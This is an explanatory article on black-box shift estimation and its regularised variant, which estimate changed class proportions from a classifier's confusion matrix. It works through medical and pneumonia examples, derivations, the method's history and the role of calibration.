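# Estimating shifted class proportions from a confusion matrix: black-box shift estimation and its regularised form

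## Class proportions that change between training and use

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for an X-ray. People often use a classifier on data whose class proportions differ from those in the labelled examples it was trained on. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE) estimates the new proportions without labels for the new cases. It needs only the classifier's error rates on older, labelled data and its predictions on the new data. It is called "black-box" because it doesn't depend on how the classifier arrives at a prediction. Regularised learning under label shifts (RLLS) is a later variant that restrains the estimate when there is little data.

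Medical diagnosis is the usual example. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on the previous year's chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. The classifier flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. The classifier is the same, so the patients must have changed. Lipton and colleagues suspect that more than 5% of them have pneumonia, because a classifier trained when the disease was very rare should lean towards "healthy" in doubtful cases. Since the classifier flagged only about 0.1% of patients in the autumn, its false-alarm rate was at most about 0.1%. If healthy lungs look the same in January, nearly all of the 5% are real cases, and there are further cases that the classifier misses. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian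 Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, similarly expect classifiers trained early in the COVID-19 pandemic to underestimate how common the illness is during a surge.

Often the mismatch comes from how researchers gathered the training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of a case-control study, which recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people although the disease may be rare outside the study. Vucetic and Obradovic (2001), in *Classification on Data with Biased Class Distribution*, encountered the problem with disordered proteins, which do not settle into a single three-dimensional structure. Crystallographers hesitate to publish failed crystallisations, which may be due to laboratory error rather than disorder, so the databases contain too few disordered proteins and nobody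 knows how common they are in nature.

### Label shift and the terms that go with it

The *source* is the setting that the labelled data come from. The *target* is the setting where people use the classifier and have only unlabelled data. The letters p and q denote probabilities in the source and the target, x is the input (such as an X-ray or a list of symptoms), and y is the true class. *Label shift* means that p(y) and q(y) differ while p(x | y) = q(x | y) for every class. For example, pneumonia may become more common while lungs with pneumonia look the same as before.

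The classifier's prediction depends only on x, so under label shift its error rates within each class are the same in the target as in the source. Lipton and colleagues prove this. The method requires only that these error rates stay the same. If the backgrounds of a set of images change, for instance, a classifier whose predictions don't depend on the background keeps its error rates.

For example, a disease might affect 10% of source patients and 40% of target patients. A classifier flags 70% of the patients with the disease (the positives) and 5% of those without it (the negatives). The *importance weight* of a class, w, is its proportion in the target divided by its proportion in the source. Here w is 0.40 / 0.10 = 4 for positives and 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.667 for negatives. A weight of 1 means that the class's proportion is unchanged. The weights are defined only if the source contains every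 class that occurs in the target. A disease that first appears after training has no weight, and collecting more unlabelled data does not change this.

The *confusion matrix*, C, is the table of joint source frequencies of predicted class (rows) and true class (columns). With its totals, it looks like this:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.070 | 0.045 | 0.115 |
| Not flagged | 0.030 | 0.855 | 0.885 |
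| Total | 0.100 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Each entry is a fraction of all source patients. Many authors, including Damke and Hüllermeier (2025) in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, instead divide each column by its total, which gives rates of 0.70 and 0.30 for positives and 0.05 and 0.95 for negatives. Either form is easy to convert to the other if the source proportions are known, but a formula meant for one will give wrong answers with the other.

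A *hard prediction* is a single class. A *soft prediction* is a probability for every class, and a confusion matrix built from soft predictions contains average probabilities instead of counts. A classifier has good *calibration* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 60% of the patients to whom it assigns a 60% chance of disease have it. Calibration differs from accuracy. If 10% of source patients have the disease, a classifier that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Calibration also depends on the population, so a classifier that is well calibrated in the source will generally stop being so when the class proportions change.

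### The contrast with covariate shift

The main alternative assumption is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes, so p(x) and q(x) differ, but the class probabilities given the input stay fixed: p(y | x) = q(y | x). Damke and Hüllermeier give the example of a classifier of opinions in social media posts that is trained on one platform and used on another. The mix of posts differs, but a given post is about as likely to express a given opinion on either platform.

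Which assumption is reasonable depends largely on the direction of causation. Label shift suits problems where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Tasche (2017) also notes this link between label shift and causation in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*. Covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the class. Lipton and colleagues show how the wrong choice can mislead, using the example of a classifier that predicts pneumonia only from whether the patient coughs. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia may rise considerably. Covariate shift assumes that this probability stays the same.

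In the example above, the estimated share of positives depends heavily on which kind of shift is assumed. Suppose that the classifier's flag is all that is observed about each patient, and that 31% of target patients are flagged. In the source, 61% of flagged patients have the disease (0.070 out of 0.115), as do 3.4% of unflagged patients. Covariate shift holds those two figures fixed, so the target would contain 0.31 × 0.61 + 0.69 × 0.034, or about 21%, positives. Label shift instead holds fixed the flag rates of 70% among patients with the disease and 5% among those without it, which implies 40% positives. Under label shift, 90% of flagged target patients have the disease, as do 17% of unflagged ones, so a negative result is much less reassuring than in the source.

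Both interpretations fit the flags exactly, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arose or tests that use more of the input than the flag.

Data may satisfy neither assumption. Spam, Tasche's example of changing data in general, fits label shift poorly because the typical contents of spam change along with its share of mail. Lipton and colleagues add that both assumptions fail when an unobserved factor influences both the input and the class.

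### Why counting the predictions misleads

The obvious way to estimate the target proportions is to run the classifier on the target data and count. For two classes, the formula in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives what the count will find:

share flagged = (true share × true positive rate) + ((1 − true share) × false positive rate)

The classifier flags 31% of patients in the target (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.31), although 40% have the disease. More unlabelled data will not help, because a larger sample only brings the flagged share closer to 31%.

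The count is correct only when the number of false alarms equals the number of missed cases. Per thousand source patients, the classifier raises 45 false alarms and misses 30 cases, so the count is slightly high, at 115 instead of 100. Per thousand target patients, it raises 30 false alarms and misses 120 cases, so the count is 90 too low. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel only when the true share is one in seven, about 14%. Damke and Hüllermeier describe this as a mismatch of aims, because a good classifier keeps the sum of the two kinds of error small, while a good count needs only their difference to be small. A fairly good classifier can therefore give a worse count than a poor one whose errors happen to cancel.

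Averaging soft predictions does not solve the problem, even though they preserve the classifier's doubt. The simplest soft version of the same classifier gives every flagged patient a 61% chance of disease and every other patient 3.4%. It is perfectly calibrated in the source, where its average prediction is exactly 10%. In the target its average is 21%, which is further from the truth than the plain count. Averaging these probabilities gives the covariate-shift answer again, because it assumes that they still hold in the target.

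| True share of positives | Share flagged | Average soft prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 10% (source) | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| 40% (target) | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| 70% | 50.5% | 32.4% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 43.6% |

Both estimates rise and fall with the true proportion, but by too little. A health authority that relied on either would underestimate the rise in cases during every outbreak.

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, found the same pattern in experiments. One text classifier, trained on 100 positives and 100 negatives, scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, which combines the share of positives found with the share of flagged items that are positive. It still overcounted positives when they were rarer than in training and undercounted them when they were more common. Across 21 text-classification tasks, with positives at 20% of the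 test set, extra training data did not bring the counts to 20%. Matching the training proportions to the test set would not have solved the problem either, because the counts came closest when positives made up around 30% of the training data. Forman also rejected adjusting the classifier's threshold during training until false positives and false negatives balance, because the threshold that balances them depends on the class proportions in the test data.

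### What the user has and what the user wants

The user starts with a classifier for k classes, n labelled validation examples from the source and m unlabelled examples from the target. The validation examples should not have been used in training, since a classifier usually performs better on its training data than on new data. The user computes C from the validation examples, and computes the vector of *predicted shares*, r, from the target examples. This vector gives the fraction of target examples that the classifier assigns to each class, here 0.31 and 0.69. BBSE then solves for the class proportions that would produce those predicted shares, given the error rates in C.

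Some users want only the proportions. Ziegler and Czyż imagine a cheap, inaccurate COVID-19 test that a large part of the population takes every week. One result might be weak evidence about the person tested, but epidemiologists could use the corrected total to track the spread of infection. Saerens and colleagues describe brain tumours that mix several types of cell. The share of each type may be relevant to the patient's outlook, but the label of any single cell is of no interest. A classifier trained on cells from unmixed tumours can estimate these shares in a new tumour.

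Other users want better decisions about individual cases. They use the proportions to compute importance weights, and the weights to correct the classifier. In the example, the classifier is right about 92.5% of source patients and 85% of target patients, although its error rates among sick people and among healthy people have not changed. Accuracy falls because missed cases rise from 3% to 12% of all patients. A corrected classifier would account for the new odds of sickness and flag more of the doubtful cases.

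### One estimator under several names

Epidemiologists had the two-class version by the 1960s. A screening test works as a classifier with two outputs, and Tasche traces the correction to Gart and Buck's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966), as do Damke and Hüllermeier. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, published in the same journal in 1978, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and gave the necessary adjustments.

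The version for any number of classes is harder to date. Vucetic and Obradovic wrote it as a matrix inversion in 2001, and Damke and Hüllermeier credit them with first describing it as a method for estimating class proportions. It is probably older, at least among statisticians, because in 2002 Saerens and colleagues treated the confusion-matrix method as the standard procedure, citing statistics books from 1988 and 1992, and proposed a rival. In a 2005 paper, Forman derived the two-class formula under the name "adjusted count" and introduced the word "quantification" for the task of estimating class proportions, which has since become its own research field.

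Lipton and colleagues named the estimator BBSE in 2018 and acknowledged that they had learned of its predecessors only after submitting their paper. Their main additions to the existing formula were bounds on its error, a test for whether a shift has occurred, the use of the weights to retrain a classifier, and experiments on images, where the input has far more dimensions than there are classes. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, says that machine learning "rediscovered and popularized" the older method, which seems fair. Pérez-Mon, del Coz and González (2025), in *Quantification via Gaussian Latent Space Representations*, treat the two names as synonyms.

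The two literatures still use separate vocabularies, and a search under one set of terms will miss much of the work under the other.

| Machine learning | Quantification research |
|---|---|
| Label shift, target shift | Prior probability shift |
| Class proportions, label distribution | Prevalence |
| Counting hard predictions | Classify and count (CC) |
| Averaging soft predictions | Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) |
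| BBSE with hard predictions | Adjusted count, adjusted classify and count (ACC) |
| BBSE with soft predictions | Probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC) |

Adjusted count returns class proportions, while BBSE returns weights. Multiplying each weight by the class's source proportion converts the weights into proportions (4 × 0.10 = 0.40 for the positives), so results about one method usually apply to the other. For example, Tasche proved that adjusted count recovers the true proportions of two classes under label shift, given the whole population instead of a sample, and this proof also holds for BBSE.

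## Estimating the new class proportions from a confusion matrix

BBSE works backwards from the classifier's predictions on the target data to the class proportions that would produce them. Write ŷ for the prediction, and let i and j stand for any of the k classes. The fraction of target cases that the classifier assigns to class i is

```
q(ŷ=i) = Σⱼ q(ŷ=i | y=j) q(y=j)                    add up over the true classes
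       = Σⱼ p(ŷ=i | y=j) q(y=j)                    label shift
       = Σⱼ p(ŷ=i | y=j) p(y=j) × q(y=j)/p(y=j)    multiply and divide by p(y=j)
       = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ wⱼ                                 definitions of C and w
```

The second line replaces the target's error rates, which we can't observe, with the source's, which are the same under label shift. Each predicted class gives one such equation, and together they form the matrix equation r = Cw. Solving it gives w = C⁻¹r. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced RLLS, starts from the same equation. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, call the confusion-matrix approach the most widely adopted way to estimate the weights.

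### What the derivation assumes

Lipton and colleagues list three assumptions: label shift holds, the source contains every class that occurs in the target, and C is invertible.

If the label shift assumption fails, the source error rates are wrong for the target, and nothing in the calculation reveals this. For example, if the classifier catches only 50% of the positives in the target instead of 70%, perhaps because the illness is milder there, it flags 23% of target patients, and BBSE estimates 28% positives when the truth is 40%. In practice, users often have to assume without testing that the error rates carry over. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and the researchers corrected its counts with error rates from 164 hand-checked pairs. None of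 those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the researchers applied the same error rates to human pairs and called this "a plausible but untested assumption".

The source must contain every target class because the derivation divides by p(y = j). If the target contains a new class, BBSE assigns its members to the old ones. Suppose that 30% of target patients have the original disease, 60% are healthy, and 10% have a new disease that the classifier flags half the time. The classifier flags 29% of patients, and BBSE estimates that 37% have the original disease. The validation sample must also contain every target class, because a class with no examples gives C a column of zeros and so makes it non-invertible.

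If the confusion matrix is invertible, only one set of weights fits the predictions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the answer is unique if the classes' patterns of predictions are linearly independent, meaning that no class's pattern is a weighted combination of the others'. A classifier that always gives the same output doesn't meet this condition, as Azizzadenesheli and colleagues note. Neither does one that can't distinguish two classes, since their columns are then proportional and any division of cases between them fits equally well. With three classes, the condition also fails if one class's pattern is the average of the other two, because a target made up entirely of that class would produce the same predictions as an even mixture of the others.

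Lipton and colleagues say that C is invertible in the typical case where the classifier predicts each class more often for its true members than for members of any other class. This condition guarantees invertibility for two or three classes but not for four. Suppose that four classes form two pairs, and that the classifier gets each class right 40% of the time, mistakes it for its partner 10% of the time, and mistakes it for each of the other two 25% of the time. The condition holds, but a target split evenly within the first pair and one split evenly within the second both give predicted shares of 25% for every class, so C is not invertible. A safer condition is that the classifier gets more than half of each class right, which guarantees that C is invertible. The user can also check the estimated matrix directly, since estimating it requires only source data.

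If all three assumptions hold, the estimated weights and proportions converge to the true ones as n and m grow. Lipton and colleagues prove this in three steps. First, by the law of large numbers, each entry of the estimated C and r converges to its true value. Second, the estimated C can lack an inverse only if some entry is wrong by at least a fixed amount. The probability of that falls exponentially with n, so the estimated C is almost surely invertible once n is large enough. Third, matrix inversion is continuous, so the estimated weights and proportions converge as C and r do. Both samples have to grow, because unlimited target data will not remove the errors in a matrix estimated from a small validation set.

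### The procedure, with the shared example

1. Set aside part of the labelled source data as a validation set.
2. Train the classifier on the rest, then fix it, including any threshold for flagging a case.
3. Run it on the n validation examples. Count each combination of predicted and true class, and divide by n to get C.
4. Run the same classifier on the m target examples. Count the predictions for each class, and divide by m to get r.
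5. Solve Cw = r.
6. Multiply each weight by the class's proportion in the validation set (its column total in C) to get the target proportions.

For the running example, take 2,000 validation patients, 200 of them with the disease. The classifier flags 140 of those 200 and 90 of the 1,800 others. Dividing the four counts (140, 90, 60 and 1,710) by 2,000 gives the confusion matrix from the first section. Of 5,000 target patients, the classifier flags 1,550, or 31%. The equation to solve is

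```
| 0.070  0.045 |   | w₁ |   | 0.31 |
| 0.030  0.855 | × | w₂ | = | 0.69 |
```

To invert a two-by-two matrix, swap the entries on the main diagonal, change the signs of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant. The determinant here is 0.070 × 0.855 − 0.045 × 0.030 = 0.0585, so

```
        1      |  0.855  −0.045 |   | 14.62  −0.77 |
C⁻¹ = ------ × | −0.030   0.070 | = | −0.51   1.20 |
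      0.0585
```

and multiplying by r gives

```
w₁ = 14.62 × 0.31 − 0.77 × 0.69 = 4.00
w₂ = −0.51 × 0.31 + 1.20 × 0.69 = 0.667   (using unrounded entries)
```

The target proportions are 4.00 × 0.10 = 40% positives and 0.667 × 0.90 = 60% negatives.

The two forms of the matrix are easy to confuse here. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, defines each cell as a fraction of all validation predictions, as here, but then presents C⁻¹r as the target class distribution. Under that definition, C⁻¹r gives the weights, and reading them as proportions would put positives at 400%. The mistake is harder to spot when the weights are all below one or close to it. Dividing each column of C by its total before inverting gives the proportions directly. Summing the results is a quick check, because proportions sum to one and weights generally don't.

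### Why the matrix needs data that the classifier has not seen

A matrix computed from training data shows too few errors, so BBSE corrects too little, and more target data would not fix this. Suppose the classifier in the example flags 90% of positives and 1% of negatives in its own training set. BBSE would then estimate 34% positives. A classifier that had memorised its training set would seem to make no errors, so the estimate would be the plain count, 31%.

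Lipton and colleagues allow the training data to be reused for estimating the error rates. They say this makes better use of the labels when n is large but introduces a small bias, which they don't know how to measure. The bias will be small if the classifier is about as accurate on new data as on its training data, which is unlikely for a large neural network. Bunse, in *On Multi-Class Extensions of Adjusted Classify and Count*, insists on held-out data for the error rates.

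Splitting the labelled data leaves fewer examples for both the classifier and the matrix. Lipton and colleagues split theirs in half at random, and report that BBSE then does worse than the baseline when the dataset is extremely small. There are at least two ways to avoid this loss. If a classifier trained on older data is already in use, all the new labelled data can go into the matrix, provided that they come from the source population. Alternatively, Bunse trains an ensemble of 100 classifiers, each on a random resample of the data. Every example is missing from some of the resamples, and the classifiers trained without it can supply its prediction for the matrix, so all the labels are used for both training and the matrix. The resulting error rates may be slightly too high, since only about a third of the ensemble is used to predict each example.

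### The formula for two classes

With two classes there is no need for a matrix. The first section gave the flagged share as a mixture of the true and false positive rates, and rearranging that formula gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.31 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40. As the true share rises from 0% to 100%, the flagged share rises from 5% to 70%, a range of 65 percentage points. The observed 31% is 26 points above the bottom of that range, or 40% of the way up.

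Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. They usually write it in terms of sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate):

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula fails when the true and false positive rates are equal, because the classifier then flags the same share of people however many are sick. The formula still works for a classifier that is worse than chance, because flagging healthy people more often than sick ones also carries information.

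The same formula now corrects scores from language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 60%, which the formula corrects to (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. In the study of AI reviewers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the corrected share of similar pairs is (raw share − 0.032) / 0.840, and a raw share of 10% becomes 8.1%.

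### An example with three classes

The matrix form is needed when there are more than two classes, because the classifier can confuse any class with any other. Suppose that a classifier sorts chest X-rays into no pneumonia, viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia. In the source, 50% of patients have no pneumonia, 30% have the viral form and 20% the bacterial form. The joint confusion matrix is:

| Predicted | True: none | True: viral | True: bacterial | Total |
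|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.530 |
| Viral | 0.025 | 0.180 | 0.060 | 0.265 |
| Bacterial | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.205 |

In the target, the classifier predicts "none" for 31.5% of patients, "viral" for 28.25% and "bacterial" for 40.25%. The equations are

```
0.450 w₁ + 0.060 w₂ + 0.020 w₃ = 0.3150
0.025 w₁ + 0.180 w₂ + 0.060 w₃ = 0.2825
0.025 w₁ + 0.060 w₂ + 0.120 w₃ = 0.4025
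```

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives w₂ = 0.5 w₃ − 1. Multiplying the third by 18 and subtracting the first gives 1.02 w₂ + 2.14 w₃ = 6.93. Solving these two equations gives w₃ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, and the first equation then gives w₁ = 0.5. Multiplying these values by the source proportions gives target proportions of 25% none, 15% viral and 60% bacterial.

The share of cases predicted as viral rose from 26.5% to 28.25%, while the true share of viral pneumonia halved. The classifier labels 30% of bacterial cases as viral, so the extra bacterial cases added more viral predictions than the drop in viral cases removed. With three or more classes, a plain count of predictions can therefore move in the opposite direction from the true share, which can't happen with two classes if the classifier is better than chance.

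Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes when C has no inverse. Merging is safe if the classifier treats the merged classes alike, or if their relative proportions stay the same. Neither condition holds for the two kinds of pneumonia. The classifier misses 20% of viral cases and 10% of bacterial ones, so its error rate for "pneumonia" depends on the mix of the two, which has changed. Using the source error rates for the merged class gives an estimate of 79% pneumonia when the truth is 75%.

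### Estimates that sum to one but can be negative

The estimated proportions always sum to one if the user inverts C exactly and takes the source proportions from C's column totals. Adding up the k equations in Cw = r shows why. The right-hand side sums to one because every target case gets exactly one prediction. On the left, each weight is multiplied by its column total, which is the class's source proportion, so each product is the class's estimated target proportion. The same holds for soft predictions, since each case's probabilities sum to one. So although Bunse warns that inverted estimates may not sum to one, as do Damke and Hüllermeier, this can't happen with exact inversion. It can happen with some alternatives, such as estimating each class separately against all the others.

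However, the equations can give negative proportions. If the classifier flagged only 3% of target patients, the two-class formula would give (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.65, or −3% positives and 103% negatives. The classifier should flag 5% even if nobody is sick, so the 3% must be due to either chance or a wrong error rate.

Small validation sets make this a practical problem. Edwards and colleagues estimate how common HIV was among pregnant participants in an East African study, where 12 of 225 rapid tests (5.3%) were positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of 2.4%. With no false positives in the validation study, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1%. The section on small samples covers what to do about negative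 values.

### Using probabilities instead of single predictions

The entry in row i and column j of a soft confusion matrix is the sum of the probabilities that the classifier gives to class i over all validation examples whose true class is j, divided by n. The vector r then holds the average predicted probability of each class in the target. Garg and colleagues justify this by treating the prediction as a random draw from the classifier's probabilities, so the original derivation applies unchanged. The probabilities need not be well calibrated, as the next section explains.

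In the first section, the soft version of the example classifier gave positives an average probability of 43.6% and negatives 6.3%, and its average over the target was 21.2%. The two-class formula corrects the target average to (0.212 − 0.063) / (0.436 − 0.063) = 0.40. The confusion matrix and the target average, r, must use the same kind of prediction. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe r as the mean of the classifier's probabilities, which is correct only with a soft matrix. Combining the soft average of 21.2% with the hard error rates would give 25% positives instead of 40%.

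Soft predictions are most useful when a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. The hard confusion matrix then has a row of zeros and no inverse. But the classifier may still give sick patients an average probability of being sick of 25% and healthy patients 8.3%, and this difference makes the soft matrix invertible. If the average in the target is 15%, the estimated proportion of sick patients is (0.15 − 0.083) / (0.25 − 0.083), or 40%.

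In other cases the gain depends on how informative the probabilities are. Bunse compared the two versions on a 28-class text-classification benchmark. With hard predictions, matrix inversion reduced the average error of the estimated proportions by about an eighth compared with simple counting. With soft predictions, it reduced the error by about a fifth compared with simple averaging. At two of the classifier settings Bunse tried, the matrix built from hard predictions could not be inverted.

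### Choosing the classifier and the source data

Lipton and colleagues recommend choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix C has the largest *smallest singular value*, σ_min, which is the smallest factor by which C stretches any vector. When σ_min is close to zero, some large changes in the weights hardly affect the predicted shares, so inverting C turns small errors in r into large errors in w. Computing σ_min requires only source data, so the user can compare classifiers before any target data arrive.

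Choosing a classifier by σ_min can give a different answer from choosing by accuracy. The example classifier is right about 92.5% of source patients and has a σ_min of 0.068. A second classifier that flags 90% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones is right about only 85.5% of source patients, but its σ_min is 0.087. It is better for estimating proportions because its flag rates for sick and healthy patients are further apart. A classifier that never flags anyone is 90% accurate but has a σ_min of zero.

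The evidence for the rule is fairly thin. Lipton and colleagues call it a heuristic and support it with one experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which they removed 80% of one digit from the source. After five passes through the data, the network had a larger σ_min than after one pass and detected the shift much better. The rule can also mislead when one matrix is hard and the other soft. The soft version of the example classifier has a σ_min of 0.040, yet it gives exactly the same estimate as the hard version for any sample, because its two probabilities are relabelled flags. It is safer to compare matrices of the same type.

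However good the classifier is, σ_min also can't exceed the rarest class's proportion in the source, so with 10% positives it is at most 0.10. If the k classes are equally common, a perfect classifier reaches 1/k, as Azizzadenesheli and colleagues note. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise collecting equal numbers of each class when the user can choose which examples to label and knows nothing about the target proportions. If half the source patients in the example were positive and the error rates stayed the same, σ_min would rise from 0.068 to 0.31, and the 2,000 validation patients would include 1,000 positives instead of 200.

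The examples must still be typical of their class. If a hospital filled out the positive class with its most severe cases, positives would look different and label shift would no longer hold. If only the validation set is balanced, the weights from C are ratios of target proportions to validation proportions, so they are wrong for the training data. Converting them to target proportions and then dividing by the class proportions in the training set gives the correct weights.

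## Why the classifier need not be calibrated

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Moreo notes. A network might give each patient in a group a 99% chance of disease when only 61% of them have it. BBSE doesn't need the 99% to be accurate. Lipton and colleagues say it works even with predictors that are "biased, inaccurate, or uncalibrated", as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. The method uses only how often the classifier produces each output for each class, which the user can measure in the source data regardless of what the outputs are supposed to mean.

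### Any fixed function of the input

Write z for the classifier's output, which could be a class, a probability or an arbitrary code. For any class y,

```
q(z | y) = Σₓ p(z | x) q(x | y)     add up over the inputs
         = Σₓ p(z | x) p(x | y)     label shift
         = p(z | y)
```

The first line can use p(z | x) for the target because the same classifier runs in both settings. No step requires z to be accurate. Garg and colleagues allow the classifier to be random, which covers a language model that samples its answers. The probability of each output must depend only on the input.

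The function does have to be fixed. Suppose a hospital flags the 10% of patients with the highest scores each week. Whether it flags a given patient then depends on who else came in, and the flagged share stays at 10% even if the disease becomes four times as common. A fixed threshold on the score avoids this. Batch normalisation, a common component of neural networks, causes a similar problem if the user leaves it in training mode, because it then rescales each case by the averages of its batch, which change with the class proportions.

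### An overconfident classifier

Suppose that the classifier in the shared example reports a 99% chance of disease for every patient it flags and 1% for everyone else. The true figures in the source are 61% and 3.4%. Its average report is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.696 for positives and 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059 for negatives. In the target, the average is 0.40 × 0.696 + 0.60 × 0.059 = 0.314, so simple averaging gives 31.4% positives. The two-class formula corrects this to

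(0.3138 − 0.059) / (0.696 − 0.059) = 0.2548 / 0.637 = 0.40

The values 0.99 and 0.01 do not affect the result. If the classifier outputs a for flagged patients and b for the rest, its average output for any group is b + (a − b) × (share flagged). In the formula, b cancels in the subtractions and (a − b) cancels in the division, which leaves the calculation for hard predictions, (0.31 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05). The cancellation fails only if a and b are equal.

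| Report if flagged / if not | Average, positives | Average, negatives | Average, target | After inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 (hard predictions) | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.310 | 40% |
| 0.99 / 0.01 (overconfident) | 0.696 | 0.059 | 0.314 | 40% |
| 0.61 / 0.034 (calibrated in the source) | 0.436 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 40% |
| 0.20 / 0.60 (backwards) | 0.320 | 0.580 | 0.476 | 40% |

The last classifier assigns a lower probability of disease to the patients it flags than to those it doesn't, and inversion still gives the right answer. If a classifier has more than two distinct outputs, changing their values can change the estimate from a finite sample, but the estimate still converges to 40% as long as the average output differs between positives and negatives.

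As the first section showed, simple averaging fails even when the classifier is calibrated on the source. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) makes the general point that even the best possible classifier for the source needs a correction under label shift.

Averaging the classifier's probabilities would work if they were calibrated for the target. The calibrated probabilities are 90% for flagged patients and 17% for the rest, and their average across all patients is 40%. But finding them without labels is as hard as estimating the class proportions. Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect method for either problem would also solve the other.

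In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) use this connection to estimate how badly calibrated a classifier is in the target, by reweighting labelled source examples with estimated importance weights. They compared four ways of estimating the weights on an image dataset with 100 classes, and RLLS gave the calibration estimates closest to the truth.

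### The confusion matrix as a form of calibration

BBSE also tolerates an uncalibrated classifier because the confusion matrix itself supplies calibrated probabilities. Dividing each row of C by its total gives the class frequencies among patients with the same prediction. A classifier that outputs these frequencies instead of its original probabilities is calibrated in the source by construction. The first section's soft classifier, which outputs 61% and 3.4%, is an example.

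Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove that the same construction works for any function of the input. The construction groups all inputs for which the function has the same value and reports the class frequencies of each group. If two groups have the same frequencies, they receive the same report, but the two groups combined also have those frequencies. The reported frequencies therefore always match the actual class frequencies among the inputs that receive that report.

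Garg and colleagues apply this result to the confusion matrix, where the function is the predicted class. In the three-class example from the previous section, the row for "viral" is (0.025, 0.180, 0.060). Dividing by its total gives 9% none, 68% viral and 23% bacterial, which all match the source frequencies. Requiring all three to match is a stricter standard than the one in many machine-learning papers, where only the probability of the predicted class has to be right.

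Calibration of this kind is a poor guide to how useful the classifier is. The construction produces the ideal classifier if the function gives a different value for every input, and one that returns the source proportions for every input if the function is constant. The confusion matrix lies between these extremes. It assigns the same 61% to an obvious case and a borderline one. Garg and colleagues attribute BBSE's lower precision compared with calibrated maximum likelihood to this loss of information.

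If the confusion matrix already corrects for miscalibration, calibrating the classifier first should make little difference to BBSE. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With a severe shift and 8,000 examples each from source and target, the median squared error of the weights from soft BBSE was 0.00092 without calibration and 0.00104 with it.

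On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same calibration method did reduce soft BBSE's error, by 23% to 38% depending on the size of the shift and of the samples. A likely reason is that an overconfident network gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so its soft matrix is not much more informative than a hard one until calibration restores the intermediate values.

Calibrating first is therefore optional for BBSE, though probably worthwhile when there are many classes. Calibration matters much more for maximum likelihood and for using the weights to correct the probabilities of individual cases.

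### What the classifier must still do

Although BBSE doesn't need a calibrated classifier, it needs one whose average output differs between the classes. If a classifier gives every patient a 10% chance of disease, like the calibrated but uninformative one in the first section, its average output is the same for every group and the two-class formula becomes 0/0.

With more classes, a classifier may distinguish some of them and not others. Suppose a classifier can recognise pneumonia on an X-ray but chooses between "viral" and "bacterial" by tossing a coin. It predicts "none" for 90% of patients without pneumonia and for 20% of patients with either kind. If the target has 25% none, 15% viral and 60% bacterial, the classifier predicts "none" for 37.5% of patients and each kind of pneumonia for 31.25%. A target with 60% viral and 15% bacterial would produce the same predictions. We can therefore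 work out from the predictions that 75% of patients have pneumonia, but not how many have each kind.

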